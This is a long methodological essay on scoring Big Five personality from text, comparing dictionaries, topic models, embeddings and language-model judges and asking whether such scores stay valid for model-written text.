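A model with thousands of weights can fit the people it was trained on extremely well and still be useless for anyone else. Cross-validation tests for this. In the tenfold version that Eichstaedt and colleagues used, the steps are:

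1. Divide the people at random into ten groups.
2. Fit the model on nine groups.
3. Predict the scores of the tenth group and correlate the predictions with that group's questionnaire scores.
4. Repeat until each group has been the tenth once, and average the ten correlations.

The people in the tenth group are new to the model, but they come from the same platform and years as everyone else, so cross-validation on Facebook data can't measure how well the model would do on essays or a chatbot's replies.

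Schwartz and colleagues used a simpler split, training on 75% of their volunteers and testing on the rest. Predictors that used only LIWC categories reached correlations between .21 and .29, depending on the trait. Those that used words, phrases and topics together reached .31 to .42. Adding the LIWC categories to that set did not improve the predictions, so the words and topics already contained the information about personality that LIWC had captured.

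### Turning a fitted model into a word list

Once the weights are fixed, applying the model takes no more than counting and multiplication. This is true even of a model whose inputs are topics. If $b_t$ is the weight for topic *t*, the topic formula lets the sum be rearranged:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + \sum_t b_t \sum_w p(t\mid w)\,p(w\mid \text{user}) = b_0 + \sum_w \Big[\sum_t b_t\, p(t\mid w)\Big]\, p(w\mid \text{user})$$

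The bracket holds one number per word, so the 2,000-topic model is exactly equivalent to a single weighted word list. Suppose 60% of the occurrences of "party" belong to a party topic with a weight of 40, 10% belong to a politics topic with a weight of −10, and the rest belong to topics with no weight. The weight of "party" is then .6 × 40 − .1 × 10, or 23. Using the word five times in 1,000 words adds .005 × 23, or about .12, to a writer's extraversion score, even if the writer means the Labour Party.

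Sap, Park and colleagues (2014) published lists of this type for age and gender in *Developing age and gender predictive lexica over social media*. They learned the weights from writing on Facebook, blogs and Twitter. The writing came from about 97,000 users, according to *Lexica*, the World Well-Being Project's download page. Free software can apply such a list to any text, but LIWC2015 couldn't, at least as of 2020, because it didn't accept weighted dictionaries.

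The weights are easy to misread because ridge regression spreads weight across words that occur together. A word strongly correlated with extraversion may therefore get a small weight if it often appears with other words that predict the trait. A word can even get a negative weight to offset too large a contribution from another word. The fitted weights are meant for prediction, and the separate correlations from differential language analysis are better for finding out which words extraverts use.

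A trait predictor can also do fairly well just by detecting that a writer is young or female and giving the average score for that group. Differential language analysis controls for age and gender, but Schwartz and colleagues did not control for them in their predictors, which is normal when the goal is accuracy. The same language features predicted gender correctly for 92% of users and age with a correlation of .84.

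How much this matters for the Big Five is unclear, but Liou, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *The online language of work-personal conflict*, give a worrying example from another questionnaire. They applied the same 2,000 topics to the posts of 2,810 American workers. Topics predicted interference of personal life with work at a correlation of .23, and age and gender alone predicted it at .21. Both predicted interference of work with personal life at .15. A trait score from a language model's text could have the same problem, since a persona prompt that makes the model write like a teenager might shift its conscientiousness score for that reason alone.

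### The most thorough test on human writers

A personality measure should do more than predict self-reports. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) evaluated a predictor using most of the checks that psychologists use for a new questionnaire. They trained it on 66,732 myPersonality users and kept another 4,824 for testing.

The researchers gave each training user 51,060 features: the relative frequencies of 24,530 words and phrases, a yes-or-no entry for whether the person had ever used each of them, and 2,000 topics. They dropped features with little or no link to the trait being predicted, then reduced the rest to 5,106 using principal components analysis, which replaces overlapping features with a smaller number of weighted combinations. They used ridge regression on these combinations to build one model per trait. Park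 and colleagues describe the result as something of a "black box", since nobody can interpret 5,106 combinations. But every step is a weighted sum, so the weights can in principle be traced back to words, and Park and colleagues note that such models can be shared as weighted word lists.

The scores correlated .38 with self-reports on average. The correlation was .34 for people who took the 20-item questionnaire and .41 for those who took the 100-item one, which suggests that some of the error comes from the short questionnaire and not from the predictor.

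For 745 of the test users, a friend had also rated their personality. The predictor's scores correlated .24 with the friends' ratings, so they reflected something that other people could also see. The scores also matched the users' self-reports about as well as the friends' ratings did (.39 against .32). This comparison favors the predictor, because the friends answered only two questions per trait. In other studies, people who know someone well typically reach .40 to .60. When Park and colleagues averaged the friend's rating with the predictor's score, the correlation with self-reports rose to .45, so each contained information that the other lacked. The friends' ratings are good evidence that the predictor is valid, but perhaps not entirely independent evidence, because Facebook friends could read the same status updates that the predictor scored.

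The scores were also stable. Park and colleagues scored the same people's writing from consecutive six-month periods, using only people with at least 1,000 words in each. The two sets of scores correlated .70 on average, ranging from .62 for neuroticism to .76 for conscientiousness. The average fell to .61 between the first and last periods, which had a year's gap between them. Retest correlations for questionnaires are typically .65 to .85. A trait measure must be stable, but stability doesn't show that it measures the trait, because a score that depended on a person's hobbies and slang would also be stable.

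Separating one trait from another was the predictor's weakest point. Scores for different traits correlated .29 on average (ignoring signs), compared with .19 between questionnaire scores. The worst case among the desirable traits was conscientiousness and agreeableness:

| Pair of traits | Correlation between questionnaire scores | Correlation between language-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | .17 | .44 |
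| Conscientiousness and extraversion | .19 | .33 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | .19 | .27 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | −.34 | −.43 |

Park and colleagues suggest that scores for different traits overlap because the traits share words. For example, "great" and "wonderful" raise the scores for both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and "damn" and "bullshit" lower both. Removing the shared words would probably separate the traits better but make each prediction less accurate. The emotion categories in LIWC have the same weakness, so learning the weights from 66,732 people didn't fix it.

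The scores also track some parts of a trait better than others. Among 348 people who had taken a much longer questionnaire, the conscientiousness score correlated .29 with striving for achievement but only .08 with cautiousness. If a judge's rubric stresses careful, deliberate behaviour, its scores could therefore differ from the predictor's simply because the two measure different parts of conscientiousness.

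### All the methods on the same people

Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the dictionaries and the open-vocabulary methods on 65,896 myPersonality users, using ridge regression to fit the weights for each. The table gives the correlations between predicted and self-reported traits. The row for topics, words and phrases repeats results from Park and colleagues and other earlier work, and the last two rows come from Lynn and colleagues' separate study of the same dataset.

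| Input | Number of features | O | C | E | A | N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICTION | 31 | .26 | .26 | .22 | .21 | .20 | .23 |
| LIWC2015 | 73 | .30 | .28 | .30 | .26 | .24 | .28 |
| General Inquirer | 182 | .33 | .31 | .30 | .25 | .27 | .29 |
| Topics | 2,000 | .43 | .37 | .38 | .32 | .34 | .37 |
| Topics, words and phrases | Over 10,000 | .43 | .37 | .42 | .35 | .35 | .38 |
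| Word2Vec embeddings | 200 | .39 | .37 | .37 | .33 | .37 | .37 (corrected) |
| BERT embeddings | 768 | .44 | .38 | .39 | .37 | .38 | .39 (corrected) |

Topics did about 30% better than LIWC or the General Inquirer, and adding thousands of words and phrases to the topics helped very little. The gain looks more modest in terms of variance explained, which rose from about 8% to 11% after adjusting for the number of features.

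The bottom two rows aren't directly comparable, though Eichstaedt and colleagues treat them as a tie between topics and neural methods. Lynn and colleagues corrected their correlations for the neural methods upwards to allow for the unreliability of the measures, and nobody had done this for the topics. The table's note gives a figure of about .734 for the correction. If Lynn and colleagues divided by .734, their original averages would be roughly .27 for Word2Vec and .29 for BERT. If they divided by its square root, the averages would be about .32 and .33. Topics would be ahead in both cases. The two studies may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that topics are better, but the table gives no reason to think that the neural methods of 2020 had an advantage on this task.

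The open-vocabulary methods need more people and more text. The table sets the figures that Eichstaedt and colleagues give for them beside those for LIWC, again counting significant links averaged over the Big Five:

| Features | Links required | People needed, using all their text | Words each, with 5,000 people | Words each, with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC2015 | 10 of 73 | 750 | 170 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
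| Topics | 100 of 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 | About 4,000 |
| Words and phrases | 200 of 11,894 | 3,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Not reached |

"All their text" means about 4,100 words per person. The number of people needed differed a good deal between traits. With topics, it was 550 for openness and 1,800 for neuroticism. The required numbers of links are judgements about what makes an interesting result, and they aren't equally demanding, since 10 out of 73 is a much larger share than 200 out of 11,894. Topics still come surprisingly close to LIWC, given that there are 27 times as many topics as LIWC categories.

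These requirements apply to discovering links. A researcher who downloads a finished lexicon doesn't need data from 1,000 people, because someone else has already collected it. But the predictors' accuracy figures all come from people who had written at least 1,000 words, so they don't apply to a single 150-word reply.

### How separate each method is from a judge model

A second method can differ from a judge model in the text it learned from, in how it processes a new text, and in whether it used human trait scores. The common options fall roughly on a scale:

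| Method | General text behind it | How it scores a text | Human trait scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary, equal weights | None, if people chose the words | Counts words | Not used |
| Linear model on words or topics | Facebook updates, for topics | Weighted word counts | Used to fit the weights |
| Linear model on embeddings | Often billions of words | Depends on the embedding | Used to fit the weights |
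| Fine-tuned network | Often billions of words | Neural network | Used to train the network |

Of these checks, the fixed dictionary works least like a language-model judge, but it can still reflect the same ideas. The psychologists who decided that "happy" belongs with positive emotion shared a culture with the people whose writing trained the judge. The judge's training text also very probably includes published research on which words extraverts use.

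A linear model on word counts adds evidence from real people. If its weight for "party" is high, it is because people with high extraversion scores wrote the word more often, whatever anyone believed about extraverts. LDA topics have slightly more in common with language models, because LDA also learns from which words occur together. But the topics were learned from Facebook updates, most of which a commercial language model used as a judge has probably never seen, and the scoring is still a weighted word count. All the methods described so far can fairly be called non-neural.

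Embeddings are where the description starts to fail, and Word2Vec is an awkward case. It trains a small neural network to predict which words appear near each other, often across billions of words, and gives every word a fixed list of numbers. If a researcher averages those lists over a text and applies a linear model, the arithmetic again reduces to one weight per word:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + \sum_w (b \cdot v_w)\; p(w \mid \text{user})$$

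where $v_w$ is the word's list of numbers and $b$ holds the fitted weights. No network is involved in scoring a new text, so the method will misread "I never party" exactly as a word list does. But a network produced the numbers in $v_w$. If general text associates "nightclub" with "party", the two words get similar lists, and "nightclub" will tend to count towards extraversion even if hardly anyone in the questionnaire sample used it. That association came from general text of the kind that trained the judge, and no questionnaire score supports it.

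It is false to call a predictor that uses BERT "non-neural". BERT passes the whole text through a transformer, the same broad type of network that today's judge models use, and gives "play" different numbers in "they played soccer" and "they went to the play". A linear model on top may have only 768 weights, but its inputs come from a network with many millions. Papers sometimes call such a predictor "simple" or "linear", which is true only of its last step. More recent predictors take their embeddings from large language models, so the embeddings and the judge could come from the same company, or even from the same underlying model.

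Fine-tuning goes further by training the network itself on people's writing and questionnaire scores, so that all its layers adapt to the task. The resulting classifier can take account of negation and context much as a language-model judge does, and can be misled in many of the same ways. The one clear difference is that it was trained on human trait scores, which a prompted judge normally wasn't. This difference disappears if the training scores came from another language model, as they might when a researcher has plenty of text but no questionnaires.

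The scale therefore doesn't rank the methods by how useful they are as checks. A fine-tuned network trained on real questionnaire scores could expose a judge that relies on a false stereotype of extraverts, while a dictionary built on the same stereotype would agree with the judge. The dictionary is the better check for errors that come from how neural networks process text. A linear model on words or topics is trained on human scores and uses no neural network, and on the Facebook data it was as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as the embeddings of its time.

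## What these scores agree with in human writing

A trait score from someone's writing can match the writer's own questionnaire answers or readers' judgments of the writer. A word count can match one well and the other badly, so a researcher who wants to use it to check a judge model has to know which one it matches.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model distinguishes how well a cue reflects a trait from how much observers rely on it. Observers can't see a trait directly, so they judge it through cues. Cue validity is a cue's correlation with the trait, which researchers usually measure by self-report, and cue utilization is its correlation with observers' judgements.

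Suppose people who swear a lot in their diaries rate themselves as only slightly less agreeable than other people rate themselves, but readers of the diaries judge them to be much less agreeable. Swearing then has low validity and high utilization. The readers are right to treat it as a sign of lower agreeableness, but they give it far too much weight.

Psychologists later put the model into an equation for the correlation $r_a$ between observers' judgements and self-reports:

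$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is the correlation between the self-reports and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them. $R_s$ is the same correlation for the observers' judgements, with its own weights. $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is 1 if observers weight the cues in the same proportions as the sum that best predicts the self-reports. $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the self-reports and judgements that the weighted sums don't predict, and it covers anything observers pick up that isn't captured by the listed cues.

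If $R_e$ is .3, $R_s$ is .6, $G$ is .8 and $C$ is 0, then $r_a$ is .8 × .3 × .6, or about .14. In this example, the observers' judgements follow the cues closely but agree poorly with the self-reports, because the cues are only weakly related to the self-reports.

A judge model is in the observer's position because it has only the cues in the text, not the writer's questionnaire answers.

### Word counts and the two kinds of report

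*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of the links between 52 LIWC categories and the Big Five, covering 31 samples and 85,724 people. The table shows the strongest link for each trait, with emotional stability as the reverse of neuroticism.

| Trait | Strongest link with self-reports | Strongest link with observer reports |
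|---|---|---|
| Openness | Words of more than six letters, .11 | Total number of words, .18 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative emotion, −.12 | Swearing, −.35 |
| Extraversion | Social words, .08 | Total number of words, .31 |
| Agreeableness | Anger, −.14 | Swearing, −.39 |
| Emotional stability | Negative emotion, −.12 | "I" and similar pronouns, −.29 |

Together, the categories explained 5.1% of the variance in self-reports and 38.5% in observer reports, equivalent to correlations of about .23 and .62. The self-report correlation is a little below the .28 that Eichstaedt and colleagues got from LIWC on Facebook, which makes sense because they fitted their weights to a single platform, while the meta-analysis averages over many kinds of text.

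Five traits and 52 word categories give 260 possible links, and 20 of them appeared in both self-reports and observer reports. Koutsoumpis and colleagues call these the "kernel of truth". Most are unsurprising. People who swear and write angrily describe themselves as less agreeable and less conscientious, and observers agree. People who often write "I" are rated less emotionally stable, both by themselves and by observers. Long words are linked to openness, and words about friends are linked to extraversion.

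The links that don't match are more revealing. The supplementary tables of *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* list every category for both kinds of report, and the two sometimes point in opposite directions:

| Trait | Category | Link with self-reports | Link with observer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Tentative words, such as "maybe" | −.06 | .13 |
| Extraversion | Negative emotion | −.03 | .12 |
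| Extraversion | Swearing | .02 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | Family | .07 | −.05 |
| Agreeableness | "We" and similar pronouns | .07 | .00 |
| Openness | Swearing | .02 | −.16 |

Observers take swearing as a sign of extraversion, though the two are barely related. They also see hedging as a sign of conscientiousness, perhaps because it sounds careful, but people who rate themselves as conscientious hedge slightly less than others. A researcher who builds a word-based score for conscientiousness therefore has to decide whether tentative words should raise or lower it, and neither choice fits both self-ratings and observers' ratings.

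### How far to trust the 38.5%

The difference between 5.1% and 38.5% is large enough to deserve some suspicion. Both figures include a correction for the unreliability of the personality measures. The correction divides a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability and can be large for short questionnaires. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory has only two questions per trait, and its manual gives a reliability of .40 for agreeableness. A raw correlation of .20 with that scale becomes .20/√.40, or .32, which raises the variance explained from 4% to 10%.

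Without the correction, the averages are 3.8% for self-reports and 24.2% for observer reports. These figures better indicate what a researcher would see when comparing word counts with actual ratings. The correction is also based on less information for observer reports, because Koutsoumpis and colleagues had to fill in missing reliability values for three of the five observer samples.

The observer reports come from only five samples, with 1,637 people in total, compared with about 84,000 for the self-reports. Two of the samples contain most of those 1,637 people. One, by Sandy, has 942 people, each rated by a single person. The other has 442 video bloggers, and *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) describes its material as one-minute videos. The raters could see and hear the bloggers, so their impressions didn't come from the words alone.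 With so little data, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the link between swearing and observer-reported agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07, so the link could be very strong or negligible.

A regression with many predictors will also explain some variance by chance. With 51 categories, noise would explain about 3% of the variance (51/1,636) in a single regression on 1,637 people, but less than 0.1% with 84,000 people. The observer regressions also seem fragile in another way. For agreeableness, the narrow LIWC categories explained 39.1% after correction, and adding the broad ones raised this to 64.4%. Broad categories mostly add up words that the narrow ones already count, so they are unlikely to contain that much new information. Adding them to the self-report regression raised its figure only from 6.5% to 6.6%.

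Even if we take the uncorrected 24.2% and subtract a few points for chance, word categories still explain about five times as much of the variance in observer reports as in self-reports. The direction of the finding looks solid, but I would not rely on the 38.5% figure.

The lens equation gives a rough test of whether these numbers are consistent. If observers weighted LIWC's cues perfectly and picked up nothing else, their ratings would correlate with self-reports at √(.038 × .242), or about .10. In the two samples that reported this correlation, the average ranged from .05 for agreeableness to .16 for extraversion, which is roughly consistent with that estimate. In the smaller sample, six raters judged each of 96 people whose daily speech Mehl and colleagues had recorded. The correlations there were higher, between .21 and .41, so those raters must have noticed something valid that LIWC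 doesn't count.

### Why the impression is easier to predict

Word counts match readers' impressions of a writer better than they match the writer's self-description, because readers and word-count tools work from the same text. If a diary is full of swearing, that affects both the reader's rating and the LIWC score. A self-report draws on years of behaviour that isn't in the text, and on any flattering or gloomy ideas the writer has about themselves.

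A LIWC-based index does not necessarily measure impressions well. The 24.2% comes from weights fitted to observers' ratings, whereas most published weights come from questionnaires. Park and colleagues trained their predictor on self-reports, and it matched self-reports better than it matched friends' ratings, though friends also know things that strangers reading a text don't. The choice of weights determines which criterion a word-based score is valid for, so "LIWC can predict personality" is incomplete without naming the criterion.

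The choice between observer and self-report weights also affects how to interpret a word-based score's agreement with a judge model. Since the judge is an observer, a score with observer weights should agree with it fairly well even if both are wrong about the writer. A score with self-report weights should agree less, but its agreement would give a researcher more information about the writer's own account.

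Some links also depend heavily on the kind of text. In the moderator analyses in the same supplementary tables, anger words correlated with self-reported conscientiousness at −.15 in informal language and −.05 elsewhere. Total word count correlated with self-reported extraversion at .23 in speech but only .03 in writing. Words about home correlated with openness at −.16 in studies that used the 2001 version of LIWC, −.07 with the 2007 version and −.03 with the 2015 version. This link may have weakened because the dictionaries changed or because researchers moved on to different kinds of text.

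Martínez-Huertas, Moreno and colleagues (2022) tried to confirm such links and failed. In *A Failed Cross-Validation Study on the Relationship between LIWC Linguistic Indicators*, they draw a harsher conclusion and present the failure as an example of how poorly exploratory findings generalise.

### The limits of trained predictors

Predictors with weights learned from data do better than single word categories, but their accuracy is also limited. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers, nearly all from 2017 or later, that predict stable psychological traits from digital records. Text is the most familiar source, but the papers also use phone logs, photographs, videos and brain recordings, so not all of the review's conclusions apply to writing.

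Only 44 of the papers clearly separated the data for training a model, choosing its settings and testing it. Without that separation, a researcher can choose settings that happen to suit the test data and report the lucky result. After removing papers with unusable measures and a few other problem cases, Novikov and colleagues had 24 studies left.

These studies reported their results in different ways, so the reviewers converted them to correlations by simulation. They assumed that true and predicted scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, generated 10 million pairs for each possible correlation, and looked up which correlation would produce the published result. When both sets of scores split people into high and low halves, the relationship has a simple form:

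$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of .40 gives an accuracy of 63%, which sounds like a different kind of result but contains the same information.

The credible upper limits for predicting self-reports were between .42 and .48, depending on the trait, while two questionnaires for the same Big Five trait usually correlate between .6 and .9. Novikov and colleagues conclude that a predicted trait can't simply replace the original one.

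Even this ceiling may be a little high for text. The .48 for openness matches the result from Lynn and colleagues' Facebook predictor, which they corrected upwards for unreliability, and the .48 for extraversion matches the result from a system that combined several kinds of social-media data. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of predictions from Facebook data, cites an earlier range of .30 to .40, which is closer to what Park and colleagues found with words alone.

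A few papers reported much stronger results. One reported correlations above .6 for all five traits, but may have used the test data as well as the training data to transform its features. Another reached about .75 for neuroticism with a dataset of 58 people. A third reported perfect classification for three traits, which is not credible, because people's own answers change somewhat when they take the same questionnaire twice.

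The review has further evidence that impressions are easier to predict than self-reports. Segalin and colleagues predicted traits from the pictures that 300 Flickr users had marked as favourites. For the same people and pictures, the estimated correlations were .22 to .28 with the users' self-reports and .54 to .70 with the ratings of strangers who had seen the pictures. With text, Sun and colleagues reached an average correlation of about .20 when predicting self-reports from essays and .36 when predicting observer ratings from video transcripts, but the texts differed as well as the type of rating.

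#### Stability, overlap and new kinds of text

Novikov and colleagues say in their abstract that predicted traits seem less stable over time than self-reported ones, but the evidence for this is thin. The studies they reviewed included only one conventional retest, in which Li and colleagues predicted personality from brain recordings and repeated the recordings 19 to 78 days later. Novikov and colleagues themselves call such tests too rare to support any conclusion. The retest by Park and colleagues is more relevant to text, and it found that predicted scores were about as stable as questionnaire scores.

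The evidence that predicted traits overlap is better. Calefato and colleagues ran a ready-made text-based tool on software developers and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five predicted traits. In two other studies, the predicted traits correlated with one another more strongly than the self-reported traits did. A prediction often correlated more strongly with predictions of other traits than with the self-report of the same trait. Park and colleagues' scores also overlapped. A strong match on extraversion may therefore partly be a match on general pleasantness.

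Predictors become considerably less accurate when applied to a different kind of text from the one they were trained on. An and Levitan trained models on Facebook posts and on transcripts of speech, then tested each on the other kind of text. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one case and from 61% to 53% in the other. If the high and low groups were of equal size, then by the formula above, the correlations fell from about .51 to .31 and from about .34 to .09.

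Akrami and colleagues got a worse result. They trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated, then tested it on two sets of texts with self-reports. *R*² was below zero for every trait, meaning that the model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average score for everyone. But the test changed both the kind of text and the kind of personality score, and a model trained on raters' impressions could be expected to do badly on self-reports even if the kind of text had stayed the same.

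### Judge models against trained models

Judge models do not need training texts with personality scores. It is less clear whether they are more accurate than trained predictors.

Wright and colleagues report the strongest evidence for language models' personality scores. In their two samples, the scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks, including purpose-built machine-learning models. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health. This evidence is valuable because Novikov and colleagues found that hardly anyone had tested predicted traits against the outcomes that theory links to them.

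Two other comparisons favoured training. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, a network trained on embeddings of Reddit text beat GPT-4o, which rated the same test texts from a prompt with no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt). In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which used a large sample of written answers to open-ended questions, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the model more, and zero-shot models did worst.

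GPT-5 mini's ratings of interviews had almost no relation to people's self-reports. This failure was unexpected, because earlier work cited in the introduction to *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* had found better results with interviews than with social media.

#### What could explain the conflict

The most convincing explanation is that trained models do better on the kind of text they learned from. The Reddit network was tested on the same kind of text it learned from, and so were the customised models for open-ended answers. Wright and colleagues' phrase "established benchmarks" suggests that they compared their judges with typical results from earlier research, not with a predictor trained on their own diaries. An and Levitan's results suggest that the difference between a trained model's performance on familiar text and on other text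 can easily be large enough to reverse a ranking.

The kind of writing probably matters too. A stream of thought or a daily diary is mostly about the writer, whereas a Reddit comment may be about graphics cards. A language model judge that follows its prompt and looks for sociable or assertive behaviour may find nothing to rate in such a comment. A trained model can still use the topic if people who discuss graphics cards in its training data tend to be introverted. But interviews are also largely about the speaker, so this can't explain the result for GPT-5 mini.

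The Reddit comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-4o. Its prompt describes the text as a person's "responses to five questions", which doesn't fit Reddit comments well. GPT-4o also rated each sequence of text separately on a five-point scale, and short sequences contain little evidence for any method to use. A trained network also has an advantage because it has learned how scores are distributed in the sample, so it can keep its predictions near the average when the evidence is weak. This reduces its error even if it is no better at ranking people.

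Averaging explains some of the success of Wright and colleagues, who found that the mean of their models' scores agreed best with self-reports. If *k* judges each correlate *r* with the self-reports and correlate $\bar{r}$ with one another, their average correlates

$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}}$$

If seven judges each have a validity of .30 and correlate .60 with one another, their average has a validity of .37. If they correlate .80, the average reaches only .33, because there is less independent error to cancel. Even at a correlation of .60, adding more judges could not raise the validity above .39. Averaging also does little for judges that are nearly useless. A validity of .05 would rise to .06, so using seven models instead of one probably wouldn't have improved the interview result much.

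Comparisons are harder still when studies label writers only as high or low on a trait, as many do. Suppose a trained model has a true correlation of .40 and a judge has .45. The formula gives accuracies of 63% and 65%, and with 500 test texts each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a study could easily rank the two in the wrong order. Some researchers also drop people with middling scores. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters would raise the same trained model's accuracy from 63% to about 70%.

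Thresholds can be a particular problem for the judge. A trained classifier learns where to divide high from low, but someone has to choose the cut-off for a judge's scores. If the judge rates nearly everyone as agreeable, as socially desirable scoring would lead it to do, a cut-off at 3 will put nearly everyone in the high group. The judge's accuracy will then look poor even if it ranks people well.

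Text can also contain the label a model is meant to predict. PsyPost's *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds* describes models that scored well partly because writers had named their own personality type. The models did worse once researchers removed those clues.

The choice between self-reports and observer reports may matter more than any of this. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the pooled ratings of 600 people. The correlations ranged from .76 to .87, and ChatGPT-4 outperformed models trained for the task. No result for self-reports is nearly as high. Pooling many raters helps by removing much of their individual error, and ChatGPT-4's training data very probably included a great deal about famous people. Still, the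 study fits the lens model well. ChatGPT-4 closely reproduced a shared impression, but the study doesn't test whether that impression was correct.

### Can a weaker instrument check a stronger one?

If a judge model is more accurate than a word list, using the list to check the model seems to have little point, because the list is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree.

For a single text, this objection is largely right. Suppose a judge's scores correlate .50 with the trait and a word list's correlate .30, and their errors are unrelated. The best estimate for any one writer then weights the judge's standardised score by about .47 and the list's by about .23. Adding the list raises validity from .50 to .55, but a researcher who has to choose between them should usually choose the judge.

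The list's inaccuracy makes it a less sensitive check on the judge, but using more texts can make up for that. If the two measures' errors are unrelated, their expected correlation is the product of their validities, which here is .50 × .30, or .15. If the judge's scores had nothing to do with the trait, the expected correlation would be zero. A study would need about 350 texts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15, which is practical because word counts take little computation.

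A more accurate check can be less useful if it shares errors with the model it is checking. Suppose the second measure is another language model, also with a validity of .50, and the two models' errors correlate .42. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation for leading models from different companies on a different task. The expected agreement is .50 × .50 + .42 × .75, or about .57. If both models had zero validity and their errors still correlated .42, their scores would also correlate .42. A researcher who took that agreement as evidence of validity would be mistaken, and scoring more texts wouldn't fix the problem.

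A check needs a known validity and errors separate from the judge's, but it doesn't need to be more accurate than the judge. Both conditions are hard to meet. The errors of a word list and a judge aren't fully separate if cheerful writing affects both of their scores. The validity has to be known for the kind of text being judged, and An and Levitan's results show how quickly it can disappear when the text changes.

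Park and colleagues' data illustrate how much interpretation this takes. Among users whom a friend had rated, self-reports correlated .39 with the predictor's scores (.38 for all test users) and .32 with the friends' ratings. If self-reports were exactly true and the errors in the other two measures were unrelated, the predictor's scores and the friends' ratings should have correlated about .12, but they correlated .24. Both may have contained the same errors, perhaps from the same status updates, or both may have captured something true that people left out of their own questionnaires. The correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations.

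A single validity figure can also mislead. Novikov and colleagues show by simulation that two measures can correlate .50 with each other while one correlates .50 with an outcome and the other −.50. This happens when the difference between the measures is related to the outcome. Real differences are usually smaller. In Carlson and Herdman's data, when two measures correlated only .30, their correlations with an outcome differed by less than .10 in 45% of cases. But a word list that is moderately valid for ranking Facebook users could, in principle, rank two groups of texts in the wrong order if the groups differ in swearing or cheerfulness for reasons unrelated to the trait.

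## Whether the scores stay valid for text written by a model

A word list that works on people's Facebook posts may fail on a dialogue written by GPT-5.2. Predictors trained on one kind of human writing already lose accuracy when applied to another, and a model's choice of words doesn't come from anyone's life or habits.

### What it means for a score to transfer

A score transfers if it has the same relation to the trait in a new kind of text as in the old one. If *L* is the language-based score and *T* is the trait, a straight line is the simplest form of that relation:

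$$L = a + bT + \text{error}$$

Here *a* is the expected score for a writer with an average level of the trait, and *b* is the number of points the score rises for each unit of the trait. Either can differ between human and model text. The scores transfer fully only if both stay the same and the error does not grow.

Suppose that an extraversion score has an *a* of 50 and a *b* of 4 for human writers, with *T* in standard deviations from the human average. If the error has a standard deviation of 9, the score correlates about .41 with the trait, close to the best word-based result on Facebook. A researcher then asks a model to write as a quiet character (*T* = −1) and as an outgoing one (*T* = 1), and the model does so perfectly. The expected scores depend on what happens to *a* and *b*:

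| Model text | *a* | *b* | Quiet character | Outgoing character | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human text | 50 | 4 | 46 | 54 | 8 |
| Shifted *a* | 58 | 4 | 54 | 62 | 8 |
| Smaller *b* | 50 | 1 | 49 | 51 | 2 |
| *b* of zero | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When *a* shifts, the quiet character scores 54, as an outgoing person would, so comparisons with human norms are wrong. Comparing the two prompts still works because the extra 8 points are in both scores and cancel out.

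A smaller *b* keeps the characters in the right order but understates the differences between them. If *b* falls from 4 to 1, the characters seem half a standard deviation apart by human standards instead of two. The researcher then needs about 320 texts per character, rather than about 20, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If *b* is zero, the scores can't distinguish the characters, however many texts the model writes.

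Scores alone can't show which of these has happened. If *b* is the same for both kinds of text, the gap between the average scores is

$$\bar{L}_{\text{model}} - \bar{L}_{\text{human}} = (a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{human}}) + b\,(\bar{T}_{\text{model}} - \bar{T}_{\text{human}})$$

A gap of 8 points could equally mean that the model writes like someone two standard deviations more extraverted than average, or that it writes like an average person and *a* has shifted by 8. Telling these apart requires a value of *T* that doesn't come from the score.

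### What counts as a model's trait

For people, *T* is usually a questionnaire score. Researchers have to use something else for a model, because there is evidence that its questionnaire answers differ from its behaviour.

The easiest substitute to obtain is the assigned persona, because the researcher chooses it and doesn't have to measure it. But it only records what the model was told to express, which may not match what it wrote. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) used a classifier built on a language model to look for the prompted trait in generated text, and compared that classifier with human annotators. Several models wrote as if highly agreeable even when the prompt asked for low agreeableness. If a word list correctly scored those texts as agreeable, a comparison with the assigned persona would count the scores as errors. Persona prompts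 also lack units, since nobody knows how many standard deviations separate "outgoing" from "very outgoing". They can show that *b* isn't zero, but can hardly show how large it is.

Human readers can rate the text the model produced. This takes several readers per text, because individual impressions differ. If two readers' ratings correlate at .30, the average of six readers' ratings has a reliability of about .72. Readers also make systematic errors, such as giving too much weight to swearing, and a judge model may well have learned the same ones.

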